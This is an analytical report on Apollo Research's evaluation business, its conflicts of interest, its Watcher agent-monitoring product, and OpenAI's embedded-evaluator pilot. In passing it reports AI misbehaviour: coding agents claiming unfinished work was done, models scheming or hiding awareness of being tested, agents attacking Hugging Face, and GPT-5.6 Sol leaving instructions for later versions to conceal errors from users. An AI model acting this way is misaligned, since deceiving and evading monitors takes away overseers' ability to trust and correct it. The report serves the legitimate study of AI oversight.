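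By July 2026, Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, all founding members who had written interpretability papers at Apollo, had left. Apollo no longer listed an interpretability team, though interpretability had been half of its original technical programme. It hasn't publicly linked this to funding, but it may never have found the large funder it wanted. Apollo still argues for deeper access to models' internal workings, but now has fewer specialists who could use it.

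Apollo has also expanded in the United States. In December 2025 it advertised its first job in Washington, DC, along with its first post for a legal and compliance manager. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced an office in San Francisco, where Apollo had three people and planned to have at least ten by the end of the year. Apollo also planned to open a Washington office in June, citing much greater interest from the US government. In July its account of its own history mentioned the San Francisco office but not one in Washington.

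Apollo has grown since 2024, but testing models makes up a smaller part of its work. In the May update, Apollo described evaluations as its second research priority, behind the "science of scheming" that Hobbhahn had called for. Apollo argued that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Tests remained central to the research, partly because researchers try to explain the behaviour that tests reveal.

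The pilot inside OpenAI also takes up a lot of Apollo's capacity, since its six evaluators are equivalent to about a sixth of Apollo's July 2026 staff.

### Watcher

Watcher monitors AI coding agents, which write software and run commands with little supervision. These agents might leak a password, delete files they were told to leave alone, or claim to have finished work they haven't done. A company's security team sets firm limits on what its agents may do, and its engineers configure the rest.

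The product has two parts. Watcher Live checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block a harmful one or steer the agent back to its task. Watcher Analyze lets a company search current and past agent sessions for failures. Apollo compares the product to software that companies use to manage employees' devices and detect attacks on them.

Apollo's monitoring team has a research group and a product group. The researchers develop ways to detect misbehaviour, and the product group builds these methods into Watcher. The researchers then learn from what happens in customers' companies. The team also plans to publish its findings so that developers can improve their own monitoring. Apollo's 2025 grant from the AI Safety Fund was for closely related work, but Apollo hasn't said whether Watcher uses anything the grant paid for.

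In a 2026 hiring post, Apollo Research wrote that "many organizations" were using Watcher and that it was getting a lot of enquiries. In November 2026, Apollo claimed on its website that the tool monitors "trillions of agent tokens a month" for multinationals and fast-growing companies that build agents, but didn't name any of them there. No customer has publicly confirmed the figure, and Apollo hasn't published Watcher's revenue, prices or number of customers.

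A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and trillions of them can come from a few customers. Coding agents reread much of their earlier work at each step, so their token counts rise quickly. A hypothetical company with 1,000 engineers, whose agents each process 50 million tokens a day, would reach a trillion in 20 working days. Apollo's claim could therefore be true whether it has two or three large customers or dozens.

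Developers are building similar tools. Anthropic's coding agent has an "auto mode" that allows or blocks the agent's next action, and OpenAI has a review system for its agent, Codex. Apollo has run pilots to look for weaknesses in both, and completed the OpenAI one in September 2026. Its commercial product overlaps with tools made by two of the companies whose models it tests.

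## Can Apollo be independent of the companies that pay it?

In November 2025 Apollo published four rules to keep its clients' money from influencing its findings. They prevent the most obvious kinds of influence, such as a bonus for a favorable result. But a client can still stop hiring Apollo, and Apollo has ties to developers beyond these fees, including joint research and a product they might buy.

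### The four rules

Apollo Research presented the rules as some details of an internal policy:

1. It doesn't accept work if the pay depends on the outcome.
2. It doesn't accept miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, or expects to evaluate, outside the evaluation contracts.
3. It keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organisation out of that organisation's evaluation.
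4. It doesn't accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

Apollo enforces these rules itself. It hasn't said who decides whether a summary misrepresents its research, or how often it has turned down work or taken someone off an evaluation.

Apollo received a 2025 grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to finance. Read literally, the ban on grants covers money that comes directly from a developer but not money from a fund that several developers pay into. The grant is a fairly small worry, because no single company can easily use the fund to reward or punish Apollo.

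### Should an evaluator take the money?

Apollo wants outside evaluation to grow into something like an established industry and argues that this requires paying evaluators fairly, so it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay "fair market value". It described this as an interim arrangement until the field matures and other ways of funding evaluations become promising. OpenAI offers to pay testers but hasn't named those that decline, so it isn't certain that it pays Apollo for testing models before release. Apollo's policy and the income it reported from frontier AI companies in 2024 suggest that OpenAI does.

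A market price is a sensible standard for an evaluator's fees. If a developer pays much more than the work is worth, the excess is a gift to the evaluator, and if it pays nothing, donors cover the cost of checking its products. But there is hardly a market to set the price, because only a few companies build frontier models and few groups test for scheming. Apollo's fees are also secret, so outsiders can't check whether they are fair.

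Apollo was more worried about client fees in 2023, when it preferred to rely on philanthropic or public money. Outsiders still raise this concern. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether clients would stop hiring an auditor after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman told CNBC that evaluators who depend on the big laboratories for revenue have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". Freedman has an interest in promoting a rival model, since he runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for government-licensed evaluators.

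The ban on outcome-based pay doesn't solve this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pays an evaluator $200,000 for each test and orders four tests a year. The fee is the same whatever the evaluator finds. But if a harsh report makes the developer 10 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere the following year, the evaluator's expected revenue for that year falls by 10% of $800,000, or $80,000, which is 40% of the fee for the test.

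*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives systematically push auditors towards results that suit management. It also warns about relying on regular contracts from one company. Apollo may have this problem, since most of the release documents on its list are OpenAI's, although its other income could make OpenAI's fees less important than the list suggests.

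Apollo could instead refuse payment from AI companies, as METR does, but it would still depend on them for access to their models. METR acknowledges that free use of these models and its work with unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Apollo would also need donors, whom it struggled to find in 2024. They may be easier to find now, since METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

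Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it from the inside, but thinks the money for evaluations should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Apollo does not rule out such a change. It disagrees with METR mainly about what an evaluator should do in the meantime.

### Joint research and endorsements

Apollo's 2025 study with OpenAI on training models not to scheme creates a different conflict of interest. If OpenAI used the method in later models, Apollo would be testing something it had helped to design, and a good result would reflect well on both of them. This could bias Apollo in OpenAI's favour. None of the four rules covers this conflict directly, and the rule against misrepresenting research would help only if Apollo noticed the bias.

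The study shows little sign of such a bias. OpenAI reported problem behaviour in its own models, and the researchers published the cases where their training had failed. The collaboration also helped the research, because Apollo probably couldn't have edited o3's reasoning without OpenAI.

Joint research could also influence which problems Apollo studies. The UK AI Security Institute writes that outside evaluators often gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". A developer that helps plan the research might prefer problems it expects it can fix. Readers would find this bias hard to detect, because each published result could still be accurate.

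One safeguard is to separate the staff who evaluate a company's models from those who collaborate with the company. METR's team embedded at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (October 2026). Apollo's published rules include no such separation, and a small organisation like Apollo would find it harder to maintain than a large audit firm would.

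Apollo also advertises its good relations with OpenAI. Its home page includes praise from OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, along with a quotation from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zaremba calls Apollo "the best place in the world for conducting scheming research" and says he is glad that OpenAI works with it.

These endorsements probably help Apollo attract staff and customers. Apollo could lose the endorsements if it fell out with OpenAI, which gives it another small reason to be gentle. Its rules deal with money and misrepresentation, so they don't cover endorsements. There is no evidence that the praise has changed a finding, and the praise matters much less than fees or access to models.

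### People who know each other

Under its recusal rule, Apollo would keep an employee who owned OpenAI shares out of an evaluation of OpenAI. Such conflicts are a real risk because, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares for some time. But the rule covers only financial interests, and an employee without shares may still have friends at a developer or hope to work there one day.

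Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluations for the government, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. METR has disclosed that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Apollo's rules don't require it to disclose such relationships.

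Two people linked to both Apollo and OpenAI have become critics of OpenAI or of the developers in general. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now sits on Apollo's board, told NPR that the companies can "almost dictate terms" to evaluators. Mikita Balesni was lead author of the 2024 paper on scheming and safety cases with Hobbhahn, and later worked at OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, Balesni and one of the colleagues, Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

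Neither case suggests that personal ties made Apollo more lenient. But two outspoken people can't show how ordinary staff behave, and anyone who softens their views to protect a friendship or career is unlikely to say so in public.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a LessWrong post by a writer at the campaign group ControlAI, criticises evaluators more broadly. It names Apollo, METR and the UK AI Security Institute as the leading evaluators. It argues that such organisations are subordinate to the AI companies because they rely on them for access, and that in practice they help with the companies' public relations. The writer also believes that evaluators sometimes have a reason to side with the companies against regulation.

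One commenter replied that expertise is rare, that financial regulators also hire from the industry they regulate, and that critics should point to specific bad decisions. Another thought that evaluators and developers belonged to the same social circle and held similar beliefs, and wanted an evaluator from outside it.

Apollo's record doesn't fit the claim about regulation well. In 2023 it argued that governments should require audits and choose the auditors, which would take that choice away from its clients. In autumn 2026, Hobbhahn warned the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

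The concern about a shared social circle is harder to dismiss, because rules about money can't prevent the problem. People with similar assumptions may overlook the same thing even when nobody is trying to please anyone. It's unclear which way this would bias Apollo's findings, though, because the circle includes both people who build AI and people who are unusually worried about it.

### Investors who want growth

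The investors who bought into Apollo in January 2026 will generally do better if it grows. This could lead Apollo to avoid upsetting the few developers that buy evaluations, or to make AI agents sound more dangerous so that more companies buy its monitoring product.

The ban on investments from organisations Apollo evaluates keeps its clients from becoming its owners. But the rule doesn't mention investors who also own shares in a developer, and those investors might prefer Apollo to evaluate that company leniently.

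When Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a company, it promised to keep expanding its research and to build the product in a separate part of the organisation. That separation and the mission seats on the board probably help, but both parts share a chief executive, Hobbhahn, whom Apollo's staff listing puts under "Monitoring & Product" as well as leadership.

It is too early to see much effect from the investment. Apollo stopped publishing recommendations on whether to release a model before the investors arrived; its last, in May 2025, was about Claude Opus 4. In the months after they invested, it declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 and reported record evaluation awareness in Meta's Muse Spark, neither of which was likely to please a client.

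### Selling protection against the risk it studies

Apollo's monitoring product, Watcher, gives it a reason to exaggerate how often AI agents misbehave. Companies have more reason to buy protection if they believe misbehavior is common, and Apollo's research could help persuade them that it is. None of the four rules covers this incentive, although exaggerating a result would break the rule against misrepresenting research.

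By July 2025, critics had accused researchers who study AI scheming of overstating their results. That was months before Apollo announced that it was building a monitoring product, Watcher, so if Apollo did overstate its early results, it probably wasn't to sell Watcher. Since then, it has reported low rates of deception for GPT-5.4 and no substantially higher risk for GPT-5.6 Sol, and has written that visible misbehaviour is declining in frontier models. A company trying to frighten customers would have had little reason to publicise these findings.

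A more serious problem would arise if a developer bought Watcher. Apollo Research planned to focus first on companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which describes the developers whose models it tests. The ban on miscellaneous grants and investments doesn't cover product sales, so a developer could become a large customer without breaking any of the four rules.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. A group of AI evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Whether Apollo meets that standard in its work inside OpenAI depends partly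 on whether OpenAI buys Watcher. No developer has publicly said it is a customer.

Apollo had conflicts of interest in its 2026 pilot tests of how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor coding agents. It could gain from harsh findings because the monitoring tools resemble its own product, and from favorable findings because the companies were also its clients. The rule against misrepresentation is again the only one that applies, and there is no public evidence of bias in either direction. Apollo has since written that it is moving away from this kind of work and will mainly do embedded evaluations.

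That move won't end the conflict. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will see some of OpenAI's monitoring systems from the inside while selling a monitoring system of its own. Developers already worry that evaluators could leak what they learn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that developers had discussed having their employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect developers' secrets but could make an evaluator more dependent on a single client.

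Apollo's policy advice can also benefit its business. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model won't be enough to assess scheming and that outside assessments of the whole training run should become standard, and it says in the same post that it intends to carry them out. Apollo deserves credit for disclosing this, and people without the same interest have reached a similar view of the problem. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models recognise their situation so well that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they don't think anyone is watching, as NPR reported.

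### What the published findings show

Apollo has often published unfavorable findings about its clients' models, including o1, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4. This would be good evidence of independence for an ordinary auditor, which would have little to gain from bad news about a client.

Unflattering findings are weaker evidence of independence in Apollo's case, because alarming results bring it attention and, since 2026, may help it sell Watcher. Under contract terms like those OpenAI has published, Apollo can also publish only the results from unreleased models that the developer approves. The published findings therefore show that Apollo doesn't always flatter its clients, but it could still soften some findings or keep quiet about the worst.

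Better evidence of Apollo's independence comes from statements that didn't help the client and made Apollo look less competent. In 2025 Apollo reported that its own early-warning tests for scheming had largely failed to predict it. It also withdrew its claim that GPT-5 deceived less when it recognised a test, after OpenAI had published the claim.

Apollo's summaries of its tests would tend to leave out bad news if it were protecting its clients, or reassurance if it were trying to cause alarm. They have left out some of each. They omit its advice against Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5's high rate of lying about a programming task, but also its judgment that o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe and its finding of no egregious misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6. Four cases are too few to rule out a small bias, but the omissions look more like the result of writing very short summaries.

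Outsiders could judge the remaining conflicts much better if Apollo disclosed more about each test. NPR reports that several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest and the conditions of an evaluation. Apollo's most useful disclosures would be whether the developer paid for the test, roughly what share of Apollo's income comes from that developer, and whether the developer also buys Watcher.

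## How much leverage does Apollo have over access and release decisions?

Apollo cannot force a developer to show it a model, allow more time for testing or act on the results. During 2026 it asked developers for much deeper access than it had. OpenAI agreed to part of this in November, four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What each side can withhold

No public agreement prevents a developer from refusing Apollo access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI auditing institute AVERI, calls this the "voluntary access paradigm". Developers also have a reason to keep outside tests short, because testing the final checkpoint can delay the launch.

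Developers can also turn to other testers. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher work on its premises for six days to study the Hugging Face attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic has released several models since February with no known testing by Apollo. Developers can use their own staff too, and Apollo accepts that those staff have far more context on the developers' training runs than an outsider could build up.

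Apollo can't easily argue that its work pays for itself. In July it doubted that a deeper assessment would save a developer much money. Developers already look for the faults that hurt a product, such as reward hacking, and are better at fixing them. Apollo thinks outsiders are needed mainly to test for hidden scheming, which developers have little commercial reason to investigate. If that is right, Apollo is asking developers to expose their secrets for testing they don't much want.

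Apollo can offer developers scarce expertise, since few groups specialise in studying scheming. OpenAI renewed its partnership with Apollo in September 2025 after their study of anti-scheming training. Apollo can also spread the cost of that expertise over several developers and make a developer's claims more believable. A company that says none of its checkpoints schemed can't publish the evidence without giving away secrets, but an outsider can examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion. This is most valuable when the public doubts the company, as it did after the summer of 2026.

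Apollo can also refuse to assess a model, though it would probably need the developer's permission to say so publicly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though Apollo had declined to assess it. Apollo would also lose the access its own research depends on if it refused.

### May 2026: white-box access

In the May post, Apollo and AVERI argued that evaluation awareness had made black-box tests unreliable for detecting deception. Their best example came from Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, about eight times the 0.8% rate at which the model stated that awareness. A tester reading only the chain of thought would have seen the 0.8% rate.

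When Anthropic suppressed a model's internal patterns linked to recognising a test, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. An outside tester without the same access can't run that experiment.

Apollo and AVERI made three demands:

1. Outside evaluators should at least get the raw chain of thought, the ability to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer).
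2. If a developer can steer a model's internal activity so that it treats a test as real, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
3. Whatever access the developer's own testers used, outsiders should get the equivalent, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

The third demand, that outside testers get the same access as internal teams, is the cleverest. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the standard rises as the developer's own methods improve. But outsiders would need to know what access the internal team had, and a developer that tested its models poorly could comply while giving them very little.

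Apollo and AVERI made recommendations to governments as well as companies. They suggested that the European Union issue guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access, and that the US government write evaluation standards into its purchases of AI for high-stakes uses. Apollo could then have cited rules as well as its own arguments in its dealings with companies.

### July 2026: examining the training run

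By July, Apollo no longer expected regulation to come in time, so it proposed training-run assessments, which developers could adopt voluntarily. In these assessments, outsiders examine the stages of training that shape a model's behaviour before release.

The proposal depends on when scheming is visible. Apollo argued that testers can in principle detect a scheming model in the final checkpoint unless two conditions both hold. The model must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing alarming under effective oversight, and its reasoning must be too obscure for testers to work out how it would act in other situations.

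A model might meet both conditions by the end of training but not halfway through. To use invented numbers, it might reason about deceiving its trainers in 0.1% of test runs early in training, 5% in the middle and 0.1% at the end. A tester with only the final checkpoint would miss the rise and fall. Testing all three would reveal it, and the tester could then ask whether the model lost the tendency or learned to hide it.

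Apollo thought scheming would likely be easier to detect during training, but was "very uncertain" about this. The assessment would also miss scheming that never became visible.

OpenAI has since published an example of behaviour that such an assessment might find. UA.News reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This doesn't contradict Apollo's reassuring conclusion about the model, which concerned only catastrophic harm. The example also shows that a developer can find such behaviour itself.

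Apollo divided the assessments into three tiers, according to what the evaluator examines.

**Checkpoint tests** need the least access. The evaluator tests intermediate checkpoints without seeing any training data. It can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or it can query the checkpoints itself and follow up on what it finds. Apollo considers the second option strictly more useful. The evaluator still needs large amounts of the model's raw reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model.

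Data inspections cover the examples a model imitated in training, the tasks and rewards used in its reinforcement learning, and records of its attempts at those tasks. Checkpoint tests show only how a model behaves in the evaluator's scenarios, whereas an inspection could show whether it had schemed in real training and been rewarded for it. An inspection could also show whether the scheming came from one faulty dataset, which is relatively easy to fix, or from a training pressure spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo worries that developers under commercial pressure will prefer the first explanation.

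**Process reviews** examine the developer's decisions. Each time the developer changed course, it would record what it had seen and how it responded. For example, a developer might find alarming reasoning and train the model on examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but the effect of doing it many times becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its thoughts. Apollo thinks these reviews would expose fewer secrets than data inspections, but nobody yet knows how much correction is too much.

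Apollo distinguished between two kinds of secrets that need different protection. Some information, such as training data, is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own computers and limit how much leaves them. Other secrets, such as an algorithm, can be described in a few sentences, and no technical control can make an evaluator forget them. For those, Apollo proposed non-disclosure agreements, which it noted financial auditors already use to handle sensitive information.

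A developer could start by sharing an outdated training run, or share only the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. It could also run the evaluator's search instructions on the data and return the scores, though Apollo thought the evaluator would still need some access to the raw data to get the instructions right.

These methods address what Apollo called a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Developers have little reason to share secrets with evaluators who lack a proven method, and evaluators can't develop one without seeing the secrets. Apollo also argued that assessments could run alongside training and, unlike tests of a final checkpoint, needn't delay a release.

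### Autumn 2026: evaluators inside the company

The Hugging Face attack came later that July. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic committed to giving outsiders access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo's four posts on the subject, dated between 29 September and 1 October, came too late to have prompted these promises. In them, Apollo argued mainly about how to carry the promises out.

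The first post, by Apollo Research, argued for "employee-equivalent" access. Besides evaluation awareness, it gave two reasons why testing a final checkpoint isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of its models and how it responds to a warning. Tests of the model alone can't show either. Apollo also said it had already taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it was probably negotiating for the role as well.

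The next day, Apollo Research proposed building the work around developers' safety claims. Evaluators would try to verify or disprove the claims, then report on them publicly. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

The third post, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), was about Hobbhahn's testimony the same day at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. He wrote that models' abilities were advancing faster than the work of making them safe. When asked to speed up code for training a small model, Claude had made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

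METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified and published his statement (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Testifying gave Apollo a public platform but no new rights. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

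Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) completed the set. It narrowed the question from scheming in general to whether models subvert their own developers. It set out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no inclination to do so.
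3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The fourth claim supports the others. If a company couldn't detect subversive reasoning, an absence of alarms in its internal records would be weak evidence that a model hadn't attempted anything. The third claim is very demanding, because one undetected attempt would make it false.

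On 19 November, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposed six more claims about the systems that watch AI agents inside a company. These include that the monitors cover every internal use, would detect a model operating outside the company's control, and are themselves trustworthy. The last matters because developers often build the monitors from their own models.

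### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November. The four claims it asked Apollo to assess are almost the same as those Apollo had published six and a half weeks earlier, which suggests that Apollo had considerable influence over what it was asked to assess. OpenAI and Apollo may have worked out the claims together before Apollo published them, but OpenAI still accepted a framework that Apollo was promoting for the whole industry.

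Apollo had less success with access. The table compares what it asked for in 2026 with the published descriptions of the pilot.

| What Apollo asked for | What the OpenAI pilot provides |
|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought (May) | Available reasoning from reinforcement learning runs |
| Ability to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards (May) | Not mentioned |
| Activations and steering (May) | Not mentioned for Apollo |
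| Tests of intermediate checkpoints (July) | Yes, for agreed models |
| Inspection of training data (July) | Relevant code, datasets and rewards |
| Review of the developer's decisions during training (July) | Records of training interventions |
| Access like an employee's (September) | Agreed claims, models and periods only, and approved employees |
| Public reports (September) | Two, which OpenAI may redact for confidentiality |

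The pilot includes something from all three of July's tiers, but much less of what Apollo asked for in May, when it wanted to look inside the models. The company apparently found it easier to share selected training records than to grant broad powers over a model.

The limits on talking to employees are especially strict. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio. This would probably make an employee hesitate to point out a problem privately. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

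OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for resolving disputes, a subject that the contract excerpts it published in 2025 did not cover.

Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October criticised the terms. Mikita Balesni wrote that during his last week he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Both have a grievance against the company, but they were well placed to see how it dealt with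 evaluators. The published terms support their main point, since they describe less access than an employee would have.

Apollo didn't get noticeably worse terms from OpenAI than METR, Transluce or Goodfire did. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, compared with Apollo's four months. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. These similar limits suggest that Apollo's terms reflect OpenAI's caution more than any weakness peculiar to Apollo.

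Anthropic has not announced an embedded role for Apollo. It named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025 and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. METR also has a team at Anthropic. Anthropic said it was discussing further pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. Apollo doesn't fit that description because it is now a company that charges developers for its work.

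Apollo called the OpenAI pilot its first, and has announced no equivalent with Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. All three signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which commits them to using outside auditors, but they can choose auditors other than Apollo.

### Laws that create demand

OpenAI linked its pilot to the White House accord, and ITPro presents the pilot as a response to political pressure. ITPro reports that California had just sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, which is legally true because the accord is voluntary. Senator Richard Blumenthal told the September hearing that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" by it. But a company facing a lawsuit has an obvious reason to want a credible outsider's opinion.

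The European Union's code of practice creates more demand for Apollo's kind of work than anything else does. Its signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. Under the code, a developer's own evaluators should have access to the chain of thought and, where appropriate, to activations. Apollo and AVERI want the EU to clarify that outside evaluators need comparable access. The code enlarges Apollo's market, but it doesn't give Apollo a right of access to any particular company, because signatories choose their outside evaluators.

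California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act is similar. These laws make it more awkward for a company to have no outside evaluator to name, but they don't give any evaluator the right to test a model.

Hawley wants developers to be liable for damage their AI agents cause. That could give companies more reason to find problems early, but also more reason to keep problems found by outsiders out of public documents.

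### Influence over releases

No published agreement gives Apollo a veto over a release or requires a developer to wait for its results. When Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, its advice had no formal weight in Anthropic's release process. The published terms of the OpenAI pilot don't tie Apollo's reports to a release decision either.

The pilot may not finish before the next releases. Apollo hadn't announced a start date, and at its recent pace, OpenAI would release two or three models during the pilot's four months. Apollo's July proposal would further weaken the link between testing and release by keeping early training-run assessments separate from the release schedule. This would remove developers' complaint about delays and leave time to fix what an evaluator finds, but no launch would have to wait for the results.

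OpenAI plans a second project with Transluce, an eight-week one or thereabouts, in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Outsiders could then learn whether findings like Apollo's influence those decisions. Mowshowitz points out that none of the first four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

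The pilot could still give Apollo more influence than its pre-release tests did. OpenAI says the assessments complement its own safety cases, which are its arguments that its models are safe enough. If Apollo reported that one of the four claims was false, OpenAI would have to respond to a published finding about its safety case.
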